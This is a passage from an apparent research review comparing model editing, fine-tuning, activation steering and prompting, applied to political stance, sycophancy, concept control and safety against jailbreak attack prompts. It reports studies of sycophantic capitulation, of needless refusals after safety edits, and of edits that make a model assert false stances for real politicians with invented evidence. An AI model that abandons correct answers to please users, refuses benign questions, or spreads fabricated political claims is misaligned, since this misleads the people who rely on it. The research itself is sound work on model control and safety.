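ROME and LoRA average about 1 on the edited question because they change the stated stance but not the evidence for it. In one example, the edited Llama answers only "Kamala Harris supports 'Absolute right to gun ownership'". The edit trained it to produce just that sentence, whereas the unedited model usually also gives evidence.

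The multiple-choice questions show the same weakness. When the model has to analyse the evidence before answering, its answer counts as correct only if the analysis supports the new stance with sourced evidence. A model can fail this test because it has learned to give short answers or because it recalls the person's real record. After LoRA, Llama fails it 99 percent of the time.

Spillover is severe. An answer that states the original stance scores at least 1, so ROME's average of 0.08 means at least 92 percent of answers about the same person's other views no longer stated it. ROME's 0.75 for other people's views on the same issue is harder to interpret. At least a quarter of those answers lost the original stance, but some of the rest may have lost only their evidence. After LoRA, at least 99 percent of answers about other people's views on the same issue lost the original stance, so Llama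 trained on one sentence about Harris and taxes rarely reported anyone else's view of those taxes correctly.

ROME probably changes other people's views less because it ties each edit to a name, and a question about John Kerry produces a different key from one about Harris. FT-M changes the same layer as ROME, yet it scored only 0.07 on other people's views in Llama. In Mistral, ROME scored 1.14 and FT-M 0.16, compared with 1.46 for the unedited model. The way ROME computes the change must therefore account for much of the difference, as it did in the GPT-J experiment by Yao and colleagues. DPO fell between the extremes in Llama, with 0.75 on the edited question and 0.79 and 0.69 on the two spillover tests.

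#### Why the steering vectors mostly failed

The steering vectors caused less spillover than most of the weight changes, but they rarely produced the target stance. BiPO, the best of them in Llama, averaged only 0.54. With CAA, the model chose the target stance in about half the multiple-choice questions but scored 0.25 when it answered in its own words.

Their good locality comes partly from having little effect. In Mistral, BiPO scored 0.09 on the edited question and left other opinions almost unchanged. In Llama, ActAdd did poorly on both measures, scoring 0.26 on the edited question while its spillover scores fell to 0.45 and 0.29.

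Cao and colleagues suggest that one pair of statements per vector is too little data to find a reliable direction. CAA normally uses hundreds of pairs. FOE therefore shows that steering fails with about as much data as an edit needs, but does not show how well it would work with more.

Two other studies suggest that more data would help only up to a point. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, including impersonations of public figures. Larger training sets allowed stronger steering, but success still varied greatly with the type of behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares broad targets with increasingly specific ones on Gemma-2-9B. The combined score of a difference-of-means vector fell from 2.76 for the broadest targets to 0.07 for the most specific. A trained vector's score fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed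 at about 3.0. One person's view on one issue is a very specific target, so a difference of means may work poorly for it, however many pairs are used.

FOE has other limits. Cao and colleagues made one edit at a time, so the results do not cover a model with many altered opinions. They also did not test the simplest alternative, prompting the model to report a given false stance. They warn that a variant of the ROME edit, which makes Llama invent matching evidence, could be misused. This variant raised the score to 1.64, although in a smaller test the score fell to zero after the user challenged the model twice.

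### Steering the model's own political stance

A model's own stance has no public record to check against, so researchers usually infer it from answers to many questions.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the Political Compass Test, in which a model has to agree or disagree with 62 statements. Its answers place it on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They first tested seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the request. Larger models tended to score further towards the libertarian left.

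They then steered one of the seven, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to see how well it separated the two kinds. The best head reached 90 percent accuracy. They selected the top 256 heads, a quarter of the total, and shifted the output of each by

α σ v

Here v is the head's difference-of-means vector, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along v. In the main experiment, the control strength α was 25, which shifted each selected head's output by 25 standard deviations along v.

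In English, this moved the model's average position in the intended direction for all 11 wordings, whether the target was liberal or conservative. The same vectors, built only from English texts, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues present these shifts as plots, so their direction is clearer than their size.

The number of unusable answers, such as refusals and irrelevant replies, shows what the steering cost. These are averages out of 62 statements:

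| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

Steering towards liberal positions in Turkish left fewer than half the statements with a usable answer, so the measured stance is unreliable. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the languages differ because Llama had different amounts of training data for them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the damage was greater in French, which Llama officially supports, than in Slovenian, which it doesn't. The amount of training data also doesn't explain why the damage in Turkish and Romanian depended so heavily on the direction of steering.

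The test also forces the model to choose an option, so its answer is weak evidence of whether it would argue for that position. In FOE, ROME did far better on plain multiple choice than on questions that required evidence, and political steering could have the same gap. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that forced answers may not reflect natural behaviour.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) extends this kind of steering to Urdu and Punjabi and aligns the vectors across languages to reduce political bias. It derives the vectors from pairs of statements based on the Political Compass Test and uses the same test to measure the result, so an improvement could partly reflect a fit to the test's wording.

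### Steering a model to keep its answer

A model can also take a position and then drop it when the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied it with factual rather than political questions. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and followed each answer with a mild doubt from the user, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect after this challenge.

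They trained classifiers to recognise sycophancy from activations in different parts of the model, then steered against the directions the classifiers had learned. For comparison, they tried random directions and a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly.

| Intervention | Sycophancy rate, Gemma | Sycophancy rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
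| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Learned direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Learned direction in feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads was the only method that clearly beat the alternatives in both models. In Llama, it lowered the rate by 26.7 percentage points, but steering the heads in a random direction also lowered it by 9 points, so the effect is only partly specific to the chosen direction.

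A direction that detects sycophancy well does not necessarily control it. In Gemma, a classifier on the residual stream recognised sycophancy with 99.6 percent accuracy, but steering along its direction did not make the model less sycophantic. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* likewise reports that the separation between two sets of activations does not predict how well steering will work. Genadi and colleagues found that the attention heads most associated with sycophancy attended particularly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. Steering these heads may work by weakening the influence of those words.

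Accuracy after the challenge also matters, because a model that never changed its answers would have a sycophancy rate of zero. This accuracy rose from 42.6 to 53.6 percent in Gemma and from 37.2 to 49.3 percent in Llama, with little change in the accuracy of first answers. The reported rates imply that Llama improved by keeping more of its correct answers. In Gemma, more than half of the gain came from correcting answers that were initially wrong, so steering did more than make the model keep its first answers.

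Steering helped less on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and ARC, where it lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points. For Llama on MMLU, the rate was slightly lower with the system prompt (58.3 percent) than with steering (58.8 percent).

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result. This may be compatible with the findings of Genadi and colleagues, who also got poor results everywhere except in a small set of attention heads. The same paper describes earlier work in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising personas reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 percent as much as a CAA vector made for sycophancy, although the two kinds of vector pointed in largely unrelated directions. If several unrelated directions reduce sycophancy, success with one of them is weak evidence that the model represents sycophancy along that direction.

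### Fine-tuning political stance

Fine-tuning easily changes a model's own political stance, but the change tends to spread to other topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this spread in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on right-leaning answers about one of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the model's answers on every topic as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1).

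Spillover here is the root-mean-square change in the average label across the other five topics. For example, if the share of right-leaning answers on each of those topics rose from 25 to 60 percent, the average label would move from −0.5 to 0.2, and the spillover would be 0.7. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, spillover ranged from 0.50 after training on gender to 0.85 after training on crime.

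To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to lean left with models trained to lean right. About 4 percent of feed-forward neurons differed strongly in activity regardless of the training topic. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on all topics. A much smaller group of neurons mainly affected a single topic.

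Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced Llama's average spillover from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as 20.6 percent, which matches the absolute fall of 0.21, but the fall is about a third of the original spillover. Spillover fell by half after training on crime but by only 8 percent after training on science, so shared neurons explain only part of the spillover. The labels had no neutral option, and the prompts asked for answers with a recognisable leaning, so the scores may exaggerate how partisan the models would be in ordinary use.

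Fine-tuning can shift a model's political stance even when the training data does not look political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a commercial model outside the size range of most of this research, on 200 economics questions. The answers leaned right or left, but they were factually defensible, were written in dry academic prose, and named no parties or politicians. A judge model then placed each fine-tuned version's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over topics other than economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning version moved 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning version 0.168 to the left. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance produced shifts about three quarters as large.

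Graham and colleagues also prompted the original model with five of the training examples. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other questions. The effect of prompting was therefore more confined to its target than that of fine-tuning, although the comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned model had seen all 200 examples.

The size of the effect appears to depend on the model and the test. In Gemma-3 12B the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On OpinionQA, an external set of survey questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved in the expected directions, but only from 0.05 to 0.01 in one and to 0.07 in the other. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data roughly halved the left-leaning shift and removed most of the right-leaning one. Scores on grade-school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original,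 so a developer who tested only for lost ability would not notice the political change.

Fine-tuning can also aim for neutrality. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) asked five models of up to 14 billion parameters for slanted summaries of transcripts from the US Congress. A judge model rated the summaries' neutrality from 1 to 5. The models averaged 1.7 without protection, 4.0 after fine-tuning with DPO, and 4.2 with a prompt that told them to present both sides' arguments and ignore the requested slant. The prompt scored higher on three models and DPO on two.

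*Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes training Gemma-3 27B to speak as a political party, first on example answers and then with DPO. The paper's reason for adding DPO is that example answers only add a partisan style to a model that still tends towards neutrality, while DPO also penalises neutral answers. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned models represented political ideologies better than the original models but still had trouble distinguishing similar positions, and adding explicit prompts helped only slightly.

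None of these fine-tuning studies includes parameter editing. FOE compares the two methods on one test, but only for reported stances. Its results cannot simply be combined with the others because the measures differ. All three teams used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but Cao and colleagues scored evidence, Gurgurov and colleagues recorded forced choices, and Zhang and colleagues labelled short answers as left or right. No study has tested whether a targeted edit could change a model's own view of one tax with less spillover than fine-tuning.

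## Experiments on topic, concept and style

Researchers have compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering much more thoroughly on topics and concepts than on stance. The usual task is to work a named concept, such as baseball, into answers to ordinary requests. Checking for a concept is easier than judging a position, so one procedure can cover hundreds of targets. These comparisons almost never include targeted edits.

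### Ranking the methods on 500 concepts

The large comparisons began in January 2025 with AxBench, from Wu and colleagues. Its concepts are descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's activation as a combination of many thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector, and its description is usually written by a language model that has examined texts that activate the feature. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

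The controlled model answered ten everyday requests per concept, in at most 128 tokens each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for concept, relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores is strict. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five. These are the combined scores, averaged over each model's two layers:

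| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting had almost no lead on the smaller model, but on the larger one its score rose by half while LoRA's fell slightly. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so the lead may be even wider in commercial systems, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

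AxBench is usually summarised as ranking prompting first, fine-tuning second and steering last, but this order depends on how one classifies LoReFT. Although Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, it leaves the weights frozen and trains a low-rank change to the activations at several layers, which makes it a form of activation steering. If it counts as steering, the best steering method beat LoRA on both models. ReFT-r1, a single vector that Wu and colleagues trained both to detect a concept and to steer towards it, also came close to LoRA. However, a vector trained only to make the example answers more probable did poorly, averaging 0.03.

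The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The difference-of-means vector did best. Given one text with the concept and one without, it would score the first higher about 94 percent of the time. But it scored poorly on steering, as in the sycophancy experiments, where a direction that detected the behaviour almost perfectly failed to control it. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept did not improve steering.

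All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. In a small check, five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with people only moderately, about as well as they agreed with one another. Averages over thousands of answers are more trustworthy than any single score.

### Better features for sparse autoencoders

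In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that sparse autoencoders had scored low because their features were poorly labelled. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to law.

To match features with tags, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag, then compared these predictions with the real tags. They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 50 times and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. In Gemma-2-9B, features chosen this way scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but still scored below prompting.

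Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper, which used other concepts, so it is not directly comparable with their own results. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many feature labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags, so LoRA might have too.

The improvement over the earlier autoencoder results is more convincing. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and the features' old labels, they got scores close to AxBench's, so a more generous test procedure cannot explain the gain. They also tuned the control strength for each feature, which they present as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept. The gain more likely comes from the choice of features and labels.

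The new features scored nearly as high as prompting on concept alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than for products.

### What each gain costs

AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, the loss of relevance and the loss of fluency. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* in October 2026, measures eleven. It covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and has 15 metrics in all:

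- one for how strongly answers express the concept
- eleven for side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two measures of social bias and two of safety
- three for how well the effect holds up: in other languages, with less training data and with different training data

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. For example, a loss of 0.2 on the 0-to-2 relevance scale counts as 0.1, a tenth of the range.

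The results below cover English requests and 50 concepts, except that full fine-tuning covers only 13 concepts on the smaller model and 15 on the larger. Both columns for each model show the change from the uncontrolled model in scores that run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
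| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

A-PSR is a version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*. It learns to reproduce a prompt's effect by steering at every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token.

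The written prompt reduced relevance the least for each point of concept gain, though it did not express the concept most strongly. On the 2-billion-parameter model, each point of concept gain reduced relevance by 0.12 points with the prompt, 0.28 with LoRA, 0.58 with full fine-tuning and 0.84 with the difference-of-means vector. On the larger model, the fixed template produced the highest concept gain in the table, but it reduced relevance 13 times as much as the written prompt did.

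Part of the damage from fine-tuning may come from its training data. The prompt used to generate the example answers required them to include the concept even if the overall meaning became less coherent. A model trained to imitate such answers would also learn to stray from the question. LoRA and LoReFT were trained on the same kind of examples, so better data might improve all three methods.

#### Why curves are fairer than single settings

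A table like this compares each steering method at one strength, so the results depend on the tester's choice of strength as well as the quality of the method. Suppose one method gains 1.2 points of concept expression with a combined side effect of 0.11, and another gains 0.8 with 0.05. Either could be better, because the first might cause less damage than the second if its strength were reduced to give a gain of 0.8. Testing each method at many strengths gives a curve of damage against gain, so the methods can be compared at equal gain.

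Yang and colleagues tested most steering methods at 14 strengths. Damage generally grew as the concept was expressed more strongly, consistent with the earlier results on preference and utility. The written prompt balanced effect and damage better than steering at every strength tested, but this lead depends on counting many kinds of damage. On a combined score like AxBench's, A-PSR did better than the prompt, improving the smaller model by 0.95 compared with 0.84. Over the full set of 500 concepts, A-PSR's average side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger.

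Weighting the eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no method beat the written prompt on both concept expression and damage. With extreme weightings, in which a few metrics counted for nearly everything, this held in 89 percent of cases for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger. The finding is therefore robust, but some users might still prefer A-PSR, which can express a concept more strongly than the written prompt but does more damage.

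The curves are less fair to prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning, which were each tested at a single setting. Multiplying the LoRA by a control strength, as Xu, Wu and colleagues did, would have given it a curve too. Without one, the results don't show whether a weaker LoRA would match the prompt's gain with similar side effects.

The choice of layer probably also hurt the simplest vectors. All single-layer methods acted at layer 20 in both models, to match the published settings of several newer methods. In AxBench, the difference-of-means vector scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model but 0.18 at layer 20. The two layers were tested on different sets of concepts, but prompting did about equally well on both sets. A-PSR acted at every layer and LoRA at four, so some of their advantage may come from acting at more layers.

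### Other languages and smaller training sets

For the language test, Yang and colleagues gave the models the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually still appeared, but the answers got worse in other ways. On the smaller model, relevance fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect, and fluency fell further for 9. The last two columns show how much of the improvement in the combined score remained:

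| Method | Relevance loss in English, 2B | Relevance loss in other languages, 2B | Improvement kept, 2B | Improvement kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% | 94% |
| A-PSR | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% | 96% |
| LoReFT | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% | 80% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 68% | 83% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% | 88% |

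The difference-of-means vector added the concept just as strongly in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance was more than twice as large. Gurgurov and colleagues found something similar with political stance. Vectors built from English texts shifted answers in other languages but sometimes made many of them unusable. A test that checked only for the concept or the stance would not detect the lost relevance or the unusable answers.

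On the larger model, the gaps between methods were smaller, and A-PSR kept slightly more of its improvement than the prompt did. A method can also keep a high percentage of a small improvement. A vector taken from a linear classifier kept 123 percent of its improvement on the larger model, but that improvement was only 0.21 in English.

The amount of training data changed the ranking too. With only 24 examples per concept, A-PSR improved the combined score by 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger. LoRA improved it by 0.39 and 0.09, and the difference-of-means vector by 0.03 and 0.21, so the vector did better than LoRA on the larger model. The written prompt, which needs no examples, improved the score by 0.79 and 1.06 in the same test.

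### Changing token scores instead

Neither AxBench nor SteerScope includes token-score control. The best recent evidence on it comes from An and colleagues, who compared SWAI, their table of word statistics, with prompting and two older token-score methods, but not with activation steering. The models had to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels and rewrite requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o then judged the reading level or tone of each text. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

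| Method | Reading level, 8B | Reading level, 1B | Politeness, 8B | Politeness, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 37.7% | 22.1% | 15.6% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% |

Prompts performed worse here than in other studies. An and colleagues used base versions of Llama, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so prompts have little effect on them. AxBench and SteerScope used instruction-trained models, so combining their rankings with these would not show that token-score control beats activation steering.

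Using the wrong table lowered SWAI's accuracy even more than shuffling the right one. When An and colleagues aimed for elementary texts but used the scores for advanced ones, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. The method also worked when the larger model continued an article freely instead of rewriting it, reaching 78.1 percent accuracy.

Three human readers recognised the intended reading level in only about 71 percent of SWAI's texts, which makes the 84.5 percent accuracy less impressive. That accuracy was also the highest among four control strengths tested on the same task. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. Token-score control therefore works well only within a limited range of strengths, much like steering.

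SWAI's effect on fluency varied by task. An and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. On the larger model, text produced with SWAI had lower perplexity than text produced with prompting for reading level (8.9 against 12.0) but higher perplexity for politeness (25.9 against 18.6). In a third test, on toxic and non-toxic continuations, SWAI had slightly higher accuracy than DExperts but a lower F1 score, which also reflects how many toxic texts a method produced when asked for them.

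#### One test with prompts, token scores and steering

In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, put prompting, token-score control and activation steering through the same test of sentiment. Their own steering method, GCAV, trains a linear classifier to recognise a concept from an activation e. The classifier gives the probability σ(w·e + b), where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. GCAV then steers along w only as far as necessary to reach a target probability. If s is the score that corresponds to the target, the required strength is

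ε = (s − b − w·e) / ‖w‖

Suppose w has length 5 and the current score, w·e + b, is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. A target probability of 0.99 requires a score of 4.6, so ε = (4.6 − 2)/5 = 0.52. An activation that already scores 5 is left unchanged. GCAV therefore avoids the overshooting that a fixed strength can cause.

The models had to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier measured success. "Arithmetic" is a token-score method that combines the probabilities of several models or prompts. ActAdd is the simple steering method based on one pair of prompts.

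| Method | Success, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Perplexity, chat | Success, Llama-2-7B base | Perplexity, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 52.8% | 2.7 | 47.8% | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 48.4% | 10.4 | 49.6% | 45.4 |
| ActAdd | 42.4% | 24.9 | 45.5% | 3.7 |
| GCAV, better version | 55.7% | 5.1 | 48.3% | 4.0 |

On the base model, Arithmetic had a higher success rate than GCAV, though its text was much less predictable. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that GCAV consistently had the highest success. On the chat model, GCAV led prompting by less than three percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 reviews, and the prompted text was more predictable. No method succeeded much more than half the time.

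Zhang and colleagues mostly give examples of topic control. When steered towards sports, the chat model described a stadium in response to a request to describe a building. Asked how to make a bomb, it still refused, but it warned against making "a bomb or any other dangerous sports equipment". Both answers mention sports, but only the first is sensible. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the sports direction while controlling formality and sentiment. With GCAV, this increased sports content and left formality and sentiment fairly stable. With ActAdd, it barely changed sports content but shifted formality and sentiment.

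### Setting the degree of a style

Most of these tests measure only whether a property is present. Some users need a particular amount of it, and prompts are poorly suited to that. In *SenseShift*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) had models replace one sentence in a story or review with one whose sentiment matched a given number between −1 and 1. SenseShift is a separate small model, with at most 395 million parameters, that fills in the missing sentence using the text on both sides. It matched the requested sentiment better than larger models controlled by prompting, activation steering or fine-tuning.

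SenseShift's success offers little guidance on how to control an existing model. Its closest competitor is more informative, since it was a Gemma-2-2B model fine-tuned with special tokens for the sentiment values rather than a prompted or steered model. However, fine-tuning had an advantage in this test. Masoudian and colleagues used the same automatic sentiment tool to label the training data and score the results, so the fine-tuned models, unlike the prompted ones, could learn the tool's scale.

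Wang and colleagues report that Style Arithmetic, which changes the weights directly, can also adjust the intensity of a style precisely and control several styles at once. An edit that controls style precisely may still alter the model's other behaviour, and SteerScope's side-effect metrics test for such changes.

### The missing edits

Style Arithmetic is also only a partial test of parameter editing, because it can change every weight that fine-tuning changed. SteerScope and AxBench test only two weight-changing methods, LoRA and full fine-tuning. SenseShift's comparison includes only one, fine-tuning, and GCAV's and SWAI's include none. None of these studies tests ROME, AlphaEdit, DINM or Steer2Edit.

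Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a weight change to a single layer, the nearest thing to a targeted edit on AxBench's concepts, and it scored about as well as LoRA. Their small test checked for side effects only on instruction-following and fluency, so it is unknown whether such a change would do less damage than LoRA.

These benchmarks also do not test limited changes, which may be what edits do best. AxBench and SteerScope give a model higher scores for mentioning the concept in every answer, even where it does not belong. Someone editing a model would more often want to change only some answers, such as making it discuss price whenever someone asks about cars and leaving its other answers unchanged. Testing this would require requests both inside and outside the target, as in the locality tests for factual edits. ROME would fit the task poorly because it needs a specific subject and a short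 answer. Steer2Edit and Xu and Sheng's style edit would be easier to include because both start from a steering vector that the benchmarks already compute. Researchers could compare the vector with its weight-edited version on the same concept.

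## Experiments on safety behaviour

The main tests of topic and style do not include targeted edits, but several safety studies do. In all of these studies, a safety score means little without a second score for what the model can still do, because a model that refuses every request or writes nonsense never gives harmful help.

### One edit against many attacks

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built the SafeEdit benchmark to test DINM, their method of editing one feed-forward matrix with a single example. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, which the researchers combined with 48 attack prompts, texts meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A classifier that was about 97 percent accurate judged whether each answer was safe.

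Defence success, the benchmark's measure of reliability, is the share of safe answers to the exact request used for the edit. Defence generalisation covers four variations of that request: removing the attack prompt, replacing it, replacing the question, or replacing both. Three further scores measure side effects on fluency (which falls when a model repeats itself), accuracy on quiz questions, and the quality of news summaries.

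Wang and colleagues compared DINM with three other editing methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and the base version of Mistral-7B. FT-L trains a single layer, MEND uses a trained helper network to compute the edit, and Ext-Sub subtracts the harmful part of a fine-tune. Ext-Sub has no score for the edited request because it learns from the whole training set. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Edited request, Llama | New question and attack, Llama | Quiz accuracy, Llama | Edited request, Mistral | New question and attack, Mistral | Quiz accuracy, Mistral |
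|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 21.2 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
| FT-L | 97.7 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| MEND | 92.9 | 30.9 | 55.3 | 88.7 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 46.8 | 55.4 | – | 41.8 | 49.7 |
| DINM | 96.0 | 77.5 | 53.4 | 95.4 | 93.6 | 47.5 |

On Llama, FT-L and MEND defended well against the request they were trained on but poorly against a new question with a new attack. DINM generalised much better, raising the average share of safe answers across the four kinds of changed request from 43.5 to 86.7 percent on Llama and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent on Mistral. An edit based on one category of harm, such as offensive language, also protected against others, such as physical harm.

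DINM did more damage than FT-L or MEND. Its summary scores fell by about a tenth on Llama and a fifth on Mistral, and it tended to repeat sentences. Some of the lost quiz accuracy came from needless refusals. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model would apologise and say it had no opinions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the edited model had learned to answer everything in the style of the one example used to edit it. Later tests found that some apparent successes of safety edits were broken text, which a classifier can pass as safe if it looks only for harmful content.

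The sentence that DINM appends to every request achieves about half of the method's improvement in safety on its own. Adding it without editing the model raised the average share of safe answers across the five kinds of request from about 44 to 65 percent on Llama and from 46 to 72 percent on Mistral. The full method raised the share to 89 percent on Llama and 97 percent on Mistral.

#### Against fine-tuning

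Wang and colleagues used a second test set to compare against fine-tuning. This comparison also included Self-Reminder, a prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly.

| Method | New question and attack, Llama | Quiz accuracy, Llama | New question and attack, Mistral | Quiz accuracy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 54.6 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
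| DPO | 77.3 | 50.1 | 91.9 | 6.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 64.3 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 41.6 |
| DINM | 87.4 | 51.6 | 94.5 | 42.9 |

DINM gave the highest share of safe answers on both models, although it beat DPO on Mistral by less than three percentage points. The methods differed more in their side effects on Mistral, which lost most of its ability to answer quiz questions after either kind of fine-tuning.

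The appended sentence makes DINM's lead less certain than it appears in the table. On the first test set, removing the sentence lowered DINM's score on Mistral for new questions and attacks from 93.6 to 60.6 percent. The unedited model scored about the same on both test sets, so without the sentence DINM would probably have done much worse than DPO. A fairer comparison would give DPO the same sentence.

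### More refusals, less ability

In 2026, Sun and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments with Steer2Edit, which converts a steering vector into small edits to individual attention heads and neurons. For safety, they combined harmful requests with two kinds of attack, the older GCG and the much stronger ADV-LLM, and counted refusals. They measured side effects as average accuracy on grade-school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

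Sun and colleagues mainly compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods. RepEngineering adds vectors at every layer, CAA adds one vector at one layer, and ODESteer uses a learned function to adapt the shift to the current activation. They ran each method at several strengths and compared refusals at equal task accuracy. Steer2Edit beat the strongest of the three by 17.2 percent on average, but CAA nearly matched it on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

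They also tested two methods that steer only selected parts of the model, ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) and AUSteer. These are the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent, with two settings for AUSteer:

| Method | Refusals, GCG | Refusals, ADV-LLM | Average refusals | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
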